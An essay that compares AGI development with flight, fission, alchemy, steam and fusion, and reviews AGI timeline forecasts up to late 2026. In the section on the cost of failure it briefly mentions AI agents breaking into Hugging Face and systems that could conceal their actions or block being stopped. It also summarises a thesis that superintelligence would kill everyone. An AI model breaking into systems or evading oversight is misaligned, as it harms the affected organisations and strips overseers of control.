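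Langley's team looked for weaknesses by building everything so light that it was close to breaking, waiting for something to give way, and strengthening that part, according to Scientific American Supplement's *The Langley Aerodrome* (1902). They could do this for years with models, but they launched the full-sized machine only twice, on 7 October and 8 December 1903, and it fell into the river both times. The New York Times' *Flying Machine Fiasco* (1903) reported that the pilot escaped the first attempt "with a ducking".

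Nine days after the second failure, Wilbur and Orville Wright, who owned a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, flew at Kitty Hawk in North Carolina. They had spent about $1,000 of their own money. They had started with gliders, and their 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they expected, as NASA recounts. They had calculated the lift from a standard formula,

lift = k × S × V² × C

where S is the wing area, V is the speed through the air, and C depends on the wing's shape and angle. They took C from tables by Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer who had died in a crash in 1896. The number k, called Smeaton's coefficient, dated from the eighteenth century.

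The brothers suspected Lilienthal's tables, and Wilbur criticised them in a public lecture. They built a wind tunnel, a wooden box with a fan at one end, tried some 200 small wing shapes in it, and then carefully measured 38 of them at many angles. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments* reports that, to their surprise, Lilienthal's tables were largely correct and Smeaton's coefficient was wrong. Engineers had used 0.005 for about 150 years, but the true value is around 0.0033. With that error alone, the brothers' wings would have produced only two thirds of the expected lift. Much of the remaining shortfall arose because their wings were stubbier than the one Lilienthal had tested.

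In 1902 the Wrights made nearly a thousand flights with a glider based on the new data, according to Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*. That was hundreds of practice flights for each launch of Langley's full-sized machine. But Langley's flying models also helped the Wrights by convincing them that flight was possible, the historian Tom Crouch says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud*.

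Langley's failure shows that success at a small scale may not carry over to a larger one. That depends on how the important quantities change with size. AI developers have measured how prediction error changes over an enormous range of sizes, which is more than Langley had done for his wings, but they cannot do the same for most abilities.

### What people predicted before the Wrights flew

In October 1903, after Langley's first failure, the New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might take between one and ten million years. It based this figure on the theory of evolution, according to Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong*. The same month, the astronomer Simon Newcomb published an article arguing that people could not fly. *They Wouldn't Believe* gives his authority as one reason Americans later disbelieved reports of the Wrights' flights.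 In a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, Newcomb thought he had demonstrated that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could make a practical flying machine. The Wrights built their aircraft from known materials, spruce and muslin, and powered it with a petrol engine.

Wilbur Wright had been pessimistic too. He confessed that in 1901 he told Orville that "man would not fly for fifty years" (Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*), though Orville remembered him saying a thousand years. Their glider had kept diving into the ground that summer, so Wilbur was probably complaining more than forecasting. A year earlier he had written that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man".

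Yudkowsky uses this story in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). A fire alarm lets people leave a building without worrying that they look foolish, and he argues that no event will let people act on AGI without that worry. Someone who cannot see how to build something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. He once asked a panel of AI experts, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two offered tentative answers. Yudkowsky concluded that people who couldn't say what was impossible in two years had no real basis for saying what was impossible in ten.

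One of his readers pointed out that a forecast can stay the same until the event happens without being mistaken. Suppose a breakthrough has a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year. The average wait is fifty years, and the chance of a breakthrough within two years is about 4 per cent (1 − 0.98²). If nothing happens in the first year, both figures are the same the next year. A sensible forecaster would keep saying "fifty years" until the breakthrough came. Such a forecast is useless as a warning, as it was in 1903, but that does not mean everything experts call distant is about to arrive.

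### Rutherford, Szilard and Fermi

Yudkowsky's other examples come from nuclear physics, and he slightly oversimplifies them. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Rutherford was talking about firing particles at atoms, and he was right that the methods of the time used far more energy than they released. Yudkowsky describes the remark as a verdict on fission, but fission wasn't discovered until December 1938. The historian John Jenkin found that Rutherford was more cautious in private, and advised a senior British official to keep an eye on the matter.

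Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in The Times. He later said he was waiting for a traffic light when he saw a way round the difficulty. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could cause two more. Eighty doublings would turn one neutron into about 10^24, enough to split every atom in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he didn't know which element would work, and for years he considered the wrong ones.

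Yudkowsky also writes that in 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. In Szilard's recollection, retold in Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Fermi's estimate was reasonable given what he knew, but he was wrong to treat a one-in-ten chance as negligible. He soon corrected that mistake by starting experiments.

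In those experiments, Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues had an advantage that AGI researchers lack. They built piles of graphite and uranium to estimate k (unrelated to Smeaton's k), the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. From a small pile they could work out what k would be in a very large one, and in 1941 they got 0.87. They improved the materials until the estimate was above 1, and only then built the Chicago pile, with good reason to expect it to work. It sustained a reaction on 2 December 1942. AGI researchers have no similar number to show how far a small system falls short of what a large one needs.

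### Alchemy, and the tree climbed to reach the moon

Early success may also lead nowhere. Dreyfus (1965) reviewed the field for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He found quick results on easy problems followed by stagnation. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years without getting good translations, and a famous chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Two AI researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus objected that this definition would count climbing a tree as progress towards reaching the moon.

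Alchemists, he wrote, had been so successful at distilling mercury from what looked like dirt that they kept trying for centuries to turn lead into gold. A better furnace could not have helped, because chemical reactions only rearrange atoms, and turning lead into gold requires changing the nucleus. Physicists can now do this, though between 2015 and 2018 the main collider at CERN, near Geneva, made only about 29 trillionths of a gram of gold from lead.

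In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Dreyfus credited the idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and still saw no reason to think that anyone was making progress towards AI. The same year, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's image network won its contest. Their success partly supports him, because researchers had to give up writing rules by hand and start again with learning. In 1965 he had quoted two researchers who complained that no program could generate its own features for recognising patterns, and modern networks now do this. But he had also expected such progress to need a completely different kind of computer, and these networks run on digital chips.

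Someone climbing a tree to reach the moon may find it hard to notice the problem, because they are getting higher. Alchemists could reliably test whether a metal was gold, but they couldn't tell whether they were getting closer to making it, since turning a metal yellower brings it no nearer to being gold. A falling prediction error could mislead AI developers in the same way. This seems less likely than it did in 1965, because current models already do a good deal of what people want AGI for, whereas someone at the top of a tree can't do anything an astronaut does.

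In 2018 François Chollet made the charge of alchemy in a different sense, complaining that machine-learning researchers rely on "folklore and magic spells" (quoted in Willison, 2018). He meant that the field lacks theory, and steam engines are a better comparison for that.

### Steam engines and fusion

Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine to pump water out of a coal mine in 1712. It turned 1 per cent or less of the coal's heat into useful work, but coal at a mine was cheap, so it was worth running. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on any such engine:

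maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

The temperatures are in kelvins, which start from absolute zero. An engine with steam at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 40 °C (313 K) can turn at most 16 per cent of its heat into work. Physicists stated the general laws of heat only around 1850, well over a century after Newcomen's engine.

Newcomen did have some science to work with. His engine condensed steam under a piston so that atmospheric pressure pushed it down, and experimenters had been studying that pressure since the 1640s. Later engineers made many improvements by comparing results. From 1811, Cornish mines published monthly figures for how much water each engine raised per bushel of coal, and average performance had roughly tripled by the 1840s. AI developers have made progress in a similar way, with partial theory, a number to improve, and rivals whose results they can see.

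Controlled fusion is a difficult case for optimists. We know from the Sun that light nuclei can join and release energy, and physicists have tried to build a reactor since about 1950, but no fusion plant sells electricity yet. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that somebody would find a method of controlling fusion within twenty years. In 1958 British scientists announced that a machine called ZETA had probably achieved fusion, then withdrew the claim within months.

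The Sun turned out to be a poor guide to the method. A cubic metre of its core produces only about 280 watts, and gravity holds the whole thing together. A reactor has to use a different fuel, at over 100 million degrees, and hold it with magnets or compress it with lasers. For fuel held by magnets, physicists measure progress by multiplying density, temperature and the time the plasma keeps its heat:

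n × T × τ ≥ about 3 × 10^21 keV·s/m³

Between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, fusion researchers improved this number by a factor of roughly 10,000. In December 2022 an American laser experiment released 3.15 megajoules from fuel that had received 2.05 megajoules, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. Fusion researchers knew what they had to reach, so they were never up a tree in Dreyfus's sense. But they had a very long way to go, and a reactor that gets only 90 per cent of the way produces no electricity to sell.

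### Yudkowsky's objection to arguing from likeness

Yudkowsky has also attacked this kind of reasoning by analogy. His *Failure By Analogy* (2008) describes an alchemist who puts lemon glaze on lead because the glaze is yellow, like gold. He writes that an aircraft flies because its wings produce lift by pushing air downwards, not because it resembles a bird, and that the Wrights could have explained this to someone who had never seen a bird. He thought that people who built neural networks because brains contain neurons could give no such explanation. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008), he called their approach "science by voodoo doll". He allowed that analogy works for simple things, such as crossing the same river again on a different log, and in mathematics, where people can quickly check whatever it suggests.

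Robin Hanson replied that noticing similarities helps greatly in understanding things. Another reader added that reasoning only from the details of one case invites bias. The Wrights used both similarities and the details of their own case. In 1900 Wilbur wrote that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings. The brothers built gliders with wings that twisted and tested the idea by flying them.

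Yudkowsky wrote that expecting a neural network to think was like building a computer in the shape of a little person and expecting it to walk. A later reader remarked that this had "aged poorly". Yudkowsky was right that resemblance to a brain does not explain why a network works, which is mostly explained by its training. But the weakness of that argument did not show that neural networks couldn't think, and he was too confident that they couldn't.

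An existence proof doesn't depend on likeness, so it avoids his objection. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky accepts that human brains prove general intelligence is possible, and denies only that anyone can infer from them when AGI will arrive. In 1988 Moravec estimated a brain's power at 10 trillion operations a second. He forecast that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and expected human-level machines to follow. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level machines did not arrive with them.

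### Four questions for any comparison

Comparing AGI with another hard venture is more useful if the comparison covers both how people might succeed and what happens when they fail. Useful questions include whether there is already proof that the goal is possible, whether small attempts can give quick feedback, whether a partial version partly works, and whether people can survive a failed attempt.

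| Venture | Existence proof | Quick feedback from small attempts | Partial version works partially | Failed attempt survivable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Birds | Yes, from gliders and wind tunnels | Yes | Yes, except perhaps for those on board |
| Nuclear reactor | None known in 1942 | Yes, from small piles | No power, but a measurable approach | Yes, though it can ruin a region |
| Gold from lead | None known | Quick, but uninformative | No | Yes |
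| Steam engine | None known | Yes | Yes, and profitably | Yes, except for those nearby |
| Controlled fusion | The Sun | Slow and expensive at full scale | No useful power | Yes, because the reaction stops |
| AGI | The human brain | Yes for checkable tasks, poor for judgement | Yes, and profitably | So far; disputed for stronger systems |

Existence proofs matter less than people often assume. The Sun is one for fusion, yet fusion power remains hard to achieve. Newcomen built his steam engine without an existence proof, and Fermi built his reactor without knowing of one. Only in 1972 did French scientists discover that uranium at Oklo in Gabon had sustained a natural chain reaction about two billion years ago. Quick feedback and useful partial versions seem to matter more. AGI does well on both, so it has more in common with flight and steam than with alchemy or fusion.

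Useful partial versions don't guarantee that a particular team will succeed. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson gives the example of Douglas Engelbart, who planned in 1962 to use computer tools to build better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding within a few years. Hanson thinks that even seeing modern software would hardly have helped the team, because good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

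### Who bears the cost of a failed attempt

The ventures differ most in whether people can survive a failure and who it hurts. Lilienthal died flying, and a 1908 crash killed Orville Wright's passenger, Thomas Selfridge, according to The Henry Ford's *The Wrights*. These early fliers had mostly chosen the risk. Steam killed many people who had not thought about the risk, including more than a thousand when the boilers of the riverboat *Sultana* exploded in 1865. The Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 forced whole towns to evacuate. In each case, other people could study what had happened and build something safer.

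Nuclear weapons raised the possibility of a failure that nobody would survive to study. In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that it could not, and the first test went ahead in 1945. Nine years later, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. The force was 15 million tons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would add almost nothing to the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands. These physicists understood the relevant equations far better than anyone now understands a large neural network.

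Yudkowsky and Soares think AGI development leads to a failure of that kind. They believe a superintelligence built anywhere with methods like today's would kill everyone, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*. If they are right, the Wrights' method would work only until someone built a superintelligence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares give critics no standard argument to answer, and the title adds that such stories can't be proved wrong. The complaint is reasonable, but nobody can test in advance the claim that people would survive, either.

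AI failures so far have been survivable. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people found out and investigated, much as they would after an air crash. This is some evidence that failures of similarly capable systems will be survivable too, but weaker evidence about systems that could hide what they had done or prevent anyone from stopping them. If failed attempts at AGI will mainly hurt the people who make them, there is a good case for letting many groups try, as there was with aircraft. But the islanders downwind of the Castle Bravo nuclear test had no say in it, and if a failed AGI could do harm on a much larger scale, its makers should not be the only ones to decide whether to take the risk.

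## Many requirements or many routes: estimating the chance of success

Comparisons with flight and fusion can suggest what helps a hard venture succeed, but they don't give a probability of success. People who estimate that probability for AGI usually break the question into parts, listing either everything that has to go right or the different ways somebody might get there. Which list they choose can affect the estimate more than the numbers they put in it.

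A conjunctive estimate multiplies the chances of several things that must all happen. With ten independent requirements, each with a 0.6 chance,

P(all ten) = 0.6^10 ≈ 0.006

or 0.6 per cent. A disjunctive estimate gives the chance that at least one of several routes succeeds, which is 1 minus the chance that they all fail. With five independent routes, each with a 0.2 chance,

P(at least one) = 1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67

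or 67 per cent. So someone who thinks that each requirement will probably work out can end up calling the whole thing nearly impossible, while someone who thinks that each route will probably fail can end up expecting success.

Both results change if the parts are correlated. Suppose AGI is equally likely to turn out easy or hard, and each requirement has a 0.9 chance in the easy case and 0.3 in the hard one. The average is still 0.6, but

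P(all ten) = ½ × 0.9^10 + ½ × 0.3^10 ≈ 0.17

which is almost thirty times the earlier answer. Now give each of the five routes a 0.4 chance if AGI is easy and none if it is hard. The average is still 0.2, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 67 to 46 per cent. In the extreme case, where everything succeeds or fails together, ten requirements are no harder than one and five routes are no better than one.

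### Ten things that would have to go right

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, made a detailed conjunctive estimate for a forecasting contest. The contest defined transformative AGI as something like AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks, including physical work, at human cost or less. Because it includes physical work, this standard is stricter than AGI in the sense used here. It excludes superhuman systems that cost too much and cheap ones with uneven abilities. Each probability in their list is conditional on the success of the steps above it.

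| Step, by 2043 | Their probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Not yet, despite large advances |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | Partly, for checkable tasks on a computer |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of a person | 16% | Partly, for tasks that models do well |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | No |
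| Massive growth in chips and electricity | 46% | Under way |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | None so far |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% | None so far |
| No derailment by war | 70% | None so far |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | None so far |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | None so far |

The product is 0.4 per cent. Most of the pessimism comes from the five technical steps, whose probabilities alone multiply to about 1 per cent.

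Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the lowest probability to the requirement that running costs be low enough. They thought computation would have to become at least 100,000 times more cost-efficient than it was in 2023, or than the brain is. Models already draft and translate text for far less than a person's wage, but on the games in ARC-AGI-3, people still cost far less than GPT-6 Astra.

Sanders defended the step about fast learning by pointing to self-driving cars. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself overnight, but a car company has to send out real vehicles and pay people to supervise them. In 2023 Sanders observed that the cars were learning more slowly than teenagers, despite massive investment. They have since improved greatly. In November 2026, Fortune reported that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's own analysis of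 more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. That month, however, California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. Sanders was right that cars need far more practice than teenagers, but a company can copy what one car learns into all the others, so slow learning delayed the technology but did not prevent it.

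No technical step is complete, but someone making the estimate today would surely choose higher numbers. Raising only the first two probabilities to 95 per cent and the one for running costs to 80 per cent gives about 7.5 per cent, nearly twenty times the original answer. Dropping the requirement for robots, which a machine does not need for intellectual tasks, raises the estimate to 12.5 per cent. Sanders said in 2023 that they would have given higher probabilities for a looser definition of AGI, such as AI that is as smart as people.

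The remaining probabilities should probably rise too. Sanders explained that the 70 per cent was the chance that no war would delay AGI beyond 2043. A five-year delay would push a project due to finish in 2041 past that date, but not one due in 2032. Greater optimism about the technical steps is therefore also a reason to worry less about wars, pandemics and depressions.

Some of the technical steps can also make up for one another. A better algorithm needs fewer chips, and cheap chips make a wasteful algorithm affordable. If there are five such factors, each equally likely to turn out better or worse than expected, the chance that all five turn out better is 1 in 32. But if a surplus in one can cover a shortfall in another, they only need to turn out better in total, and the chance of that is 1 in 2.

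### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50 per cent chance of passing each one, or about 2 per cent overall. By the following March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 per cent, and Trump won the nomination.

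In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses this case to describe three mistakes. First, people forget that the probability they give each stage should assume success at all the earlier ones. A candidate who has won four contests is stronger than the forecaster thought, but even forecasters who know this rule find it hard to imagine being surprised four times in a row, so they adjust too little. Second, people overlook other ways of reaching a stage. Third, they prefer middling probabilities, so they can make anything look unlikely by adding stages, as a motivated sceptic will be tempted to do. Even a 90 per cent chance at each of twenty stages gives only 12 per cent overall.

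The multiplication itself is sound, as long as each probability takes the earlier steps into account:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replied that two examples cannot show whether the method usually helps or hurts. He thinks it makes people consider each step and avoid the common mistake of planning as if nothing will go wrong. Companies routinely use it to predict how many people who see an advertisement will buy something, and it works fairly well. A commenter who took part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the best forecasters used it all the time.

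Estimating the chance of success step by step is much less reliable for AGI than for online sales. An online retailer can estimate the probability of each step from thousands of past customers, but nobody has a record of how often cheap robots follow the invention of AGI algorithms. Listing the steps can still show where people disagree.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the problem and used conditional probabilities. Sanders said that some of the later figures would have been far lower otherwise. Those figures still look low. The estimates for the fourth and fifth steps are conditional on somebody having found the algorithms, a fast way to learn and a way to run an AGI for less than $25 an hour. Such a system could do much of the engineering for robots and chip factories, yet they gave robots 60 per cent and chips 46. Sanders thought the main disagreement with one critic was over how fast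 AI would improve itself, which affects nearly every row of the table.

### Several routes to the same place

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes five possible routes to an intellect far beyond any person's: artificial intelligence, a computer simulation of a whole human brain, biological enhancement, implants that connect brains to computers, and better networks and organisations. Bostrom argued that having several routes makes it more likely that at least one will succeed.

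Most of these routes add little to the near-term chance of AGI. Only artificial intelligence and brain simulation would produce a thinking machine directly. Enhanced people might become better AI researchers, but a child born with improved genes would take twenty years or more to start work. To simulate a brain, researchers would have to scan it in very fine detail, trace its connections and work out how each part behaves. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has around 600,000 times as many. If the routes are independent, and artificial intelligence has a 50 per cent chance of producing AGI by some date while the other four have 2 per cent each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 54 per cent.

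There are also several routes within artificial intelligence, such as larger language models, more reinforcement learning, agents that keep learning, and world models trained on video. Lehman and Stanley's experiments with novelty search suggest that the successful route might be one nobody is considering. But all these routes use similar chips and compete for the same money and researchers, so a chip shortage or a ban would hold them all back. If Landgrebe and Smith are right that no computer can do what a mind does, they will all fail.

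A forecaster can inflate the estimated chance of success by listing many routes, as easily as a sceptic can shrink it by listing many requirements. Fifteen independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each give a 79 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and few people would object to 10 per cent for any one of them. People who argue this way often say only that there are many ways to succeed, without giving numbers that anyone could check.

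### Why a forecast based on a known method may be late

Yudkowsky makes a more careful argument in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He thinks the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about making minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. If C is the available computing power, K is knowledge and R is the requirement, AGI becomes possible in the first year t when

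C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Forecasters can draw a fairly smooth graph of C, but K is hard to measure and almost nothing is known about R. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, people who didn't know today's minimum could tell only that the danger was growing, not when the disaster would happen.

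The human brain does not determine R either. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a chip can do billions of operations per second, one after another. Yudkowsky also puts the brain's energy use at around half a million times the physical minimum for its computation. He is therefore confident that people who understood what they were doing could build an equally capable mind with less computing power than a brain uses. He does not claim to know when anyone will understand enough.

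If someone discovers a method that needs less computing power, AGI will arrive before any date calculated from known methods. If computing power grows tenfold every four years and the best known method needs a million times more than anyone has, the wait is 24 years. A new method that needs only a thousandth as much would cut the wait to 12. A forecaster cannot describe a method that nobody has invented, but can reasonably expect somebody to find one in 24 years of trying. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought that if AGI came in 2040, it would come by a route that people did not yet know how to take. If it came in 2025, the route might already be known, but a forecast of 2050 would still be wrong.

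A weakness of this argument is that the known method might never work at any affordable scale. The estimated date would then be too early unless somebody found another method in time. Yudkowsky suspected this of language models, and thought a scaled-up GPT-3 would probably stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Later models have gone far past that level, though with much more reinforcement learning than GPT-3 had.

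### A forecast that ignores how AI works

All these estimates depend on opinions about the technology. Tom Davidson tried to avoid such opinions in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on the risks of advanced AI. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI research and that nobody had built AGI yet. He asked what probability this person should assign to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

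The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that after n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(n + 2). Counting each year from 1956 to 2020 as one attempt gives 64 failures, so the chance for the next year is 1/66 and the chance by 2036 is about 20 per cent. But by the same rule, the researchers at Dartmouth in 1956 had a 50 per cent chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast.

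Davidson therefore started from a much lower first-year chance, 1/N. After n years of failure, the chance for the next year is

p = 1/(N + n/v)

where v sets how strongly each failure counts. He mostly used v = 1. With N = 300 and 64 failures, p is 1/364. The chance of failing again is therefore 363/364 in the next year, 364/365 in the year after, and so on up to 378/379 in the sixteenth year. When these are multiplied together, each top number cancels the bottom number before it:

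P(no AGI by 2036) = 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

P(AGI by 2036) = 16/379 ≈ 4.2%

The 64 years of failure hardly change the estimate. In 1956 the same formula would have given a chance of 16/315, or 5.1 per cent, for the first sixteen years. Someone who expected AGI to be very hard from the start would not be very surprised by decades without it. Davidson concluded that a forecast well below 5 per cent for AGI by 2036 must come mainly from a belief that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

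The answer therefore depends mostly on the choice of 1 in 300. Davidson listed 11 ambitious technologies that serious scientific fields had set out to develop and succeeded in developing, in a median of 75 years. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 implies a 25 per cent chance of success within a century, which he considered a conservative reading of that record. He thought anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 was reasonable, which gives a 1.5 to 9 per cent chance of success by 2036. The choice of v also matters. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives the example of a chance that starts at 1 in 100. After 100 failures it falls to 1 in 200 if v is 1, but only to 1 in 110 if v is 10.

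Davidson also tried counting effort instead of years. If each 1 per cent increase in total research counts as one attempt, the chance by 2036 rises to 8 per cent. If each 1 per cent increase in the largest training run counts as one, it rises to 15 per cent, because training runs were growing fast. After combining these versions and allowing a 10 per cent chance that AGI is impossible, he settled on 8 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent.

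He also tested conjunctive versions in which AGI needs several breakthroughs. These give much lower chances in the early decades but similar ones for 2036, because someone who knows only that AGI has not arrived cannot tell how many breakthroughs remain.

The method leaves out what AI systems can do, which is the evidence most people would look at first. Davidson acknowledged this and thought it made his near-term figures too high, since the systems of 2021 were nowhere near AGI. Given what current models can do, the omission now makes the figures too low. If 2026 ends without AGI, the simple version gives a chance of 10/379, or 2.6 per cent, for the ten years to 2036, because the only change it counts since 2020 is six more failures. The calculation is therefore a poor forecast, though it is still a good answer to anyone who thinks that past failure makes AGI very unlikely.

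### What happened to the biological anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the same foundation and is now at METR, based a forecast on the technology itself. Her 2020 report, known as biological anchors, estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI with the methods of the time and when somebody could afford it. Since nobody knew how much was needed, she took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology. Some started from the computing power of a human brain and estimated the computation needed to train a network of similar power. That amount depends on whether the network can learn from tasks that take seconds or needs to practise ones that take years. The highest guess was the computation needed to replay evolution.

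She compared the result with the growth of effective compute, the amount of computation a developer can afford multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Her median date for AGI was in the early 2050s. This is the report Yudkowsky attacked in 2021.

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, reviews the forecast. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, as had Davidson in a 2023 update of her model. In 2025 John Crox checked this against Epoch AI's data and found a factor of 10.7. The computation that developers could afford had alone grown by a factor of 3.6 a year, and algorithms had become about 3 times more efficient each year.

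Alexander describes the gap that AI had to cross as twelve orders of magnitude, which would take it from about 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 to 10^35. At a steady rate of growth,

years needed = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth)

This gives about 22 years at 3.6 times a year, or 2042 counting from 2020, and about 12 years at 10.7 times a year, or 2032. Cotra's date was later than 2042 partly because she expected growth in spending to slow. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's more detailed model, it gave 2030.

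Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra's main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match the 2012 network of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had halved every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards AGI would be slower, because researchers cannot measure it as directly as progress on one fixed test. Her figure of 1.3 times a year implies that the computation needed halves about every 32 months, rather than about every 8 as measured. Correcting this number alone would reduce the 22 years to about 13. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

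Alexander thinks the episode shows that such models are valuable but easily go wrong, since one bad estimate threw an otherwise good forecast off by about twenty years. Cotra's model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, had already criticised the model for using single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Using a range of values would have made very early dates look more plausible.

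AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet say whether 2030 is right. The corrected model agrees with current opinion, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because forecasters have been watching the same trends in computing and algorithms.

Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come before the 2050s because either neural networks would lead to it sooner than Cotra expected or somebody would find a better approach. So far, progress in neural networks has moved the expected date earlier. Alexander does not count long reasoning, which developers added in 2024, as the sort of new approach Yudkowsky had in mind. That seems right, since it combined language models with reinforcement learning, and both already existed in 2020. Yudkowsky's conclusion that the 2050s were too late has held up well, but he had expected neural networks to stall.

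### Forecasts in late 2026

AGI forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to 2050, partly because people are predicting different things. Lee (2026) compares several in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article about whether such predictions can be scored. In October the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted AGI in 2027 without defining it. The report had marked two of its previous ten predictions right, five partly right and three wrong.

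In June the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts from LEAP, its panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). Their median forecast was 2050 for AI that outperforms even top experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. They answered in April and May, before GPT-6 Astra and most of the year's famous proofs.

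Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a good rule would have been to expect whatever these leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months. This suggests that 2050 is too late an estimate, though the people who forecast best over 18 months may not be the best at predicting the next 24 years.

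The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has revised its forecasts several times this year. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people in 2027. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February the group judged real progress to be about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario and moved its forecast for AGI to between 2029 and 2032. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

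By 10 November the group expected an even harder milestone in 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls it a Superhuman AI Researcher, meaning that a company would choose AI researchers working alone over the best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50 per cent chance of reaching it before 2029.

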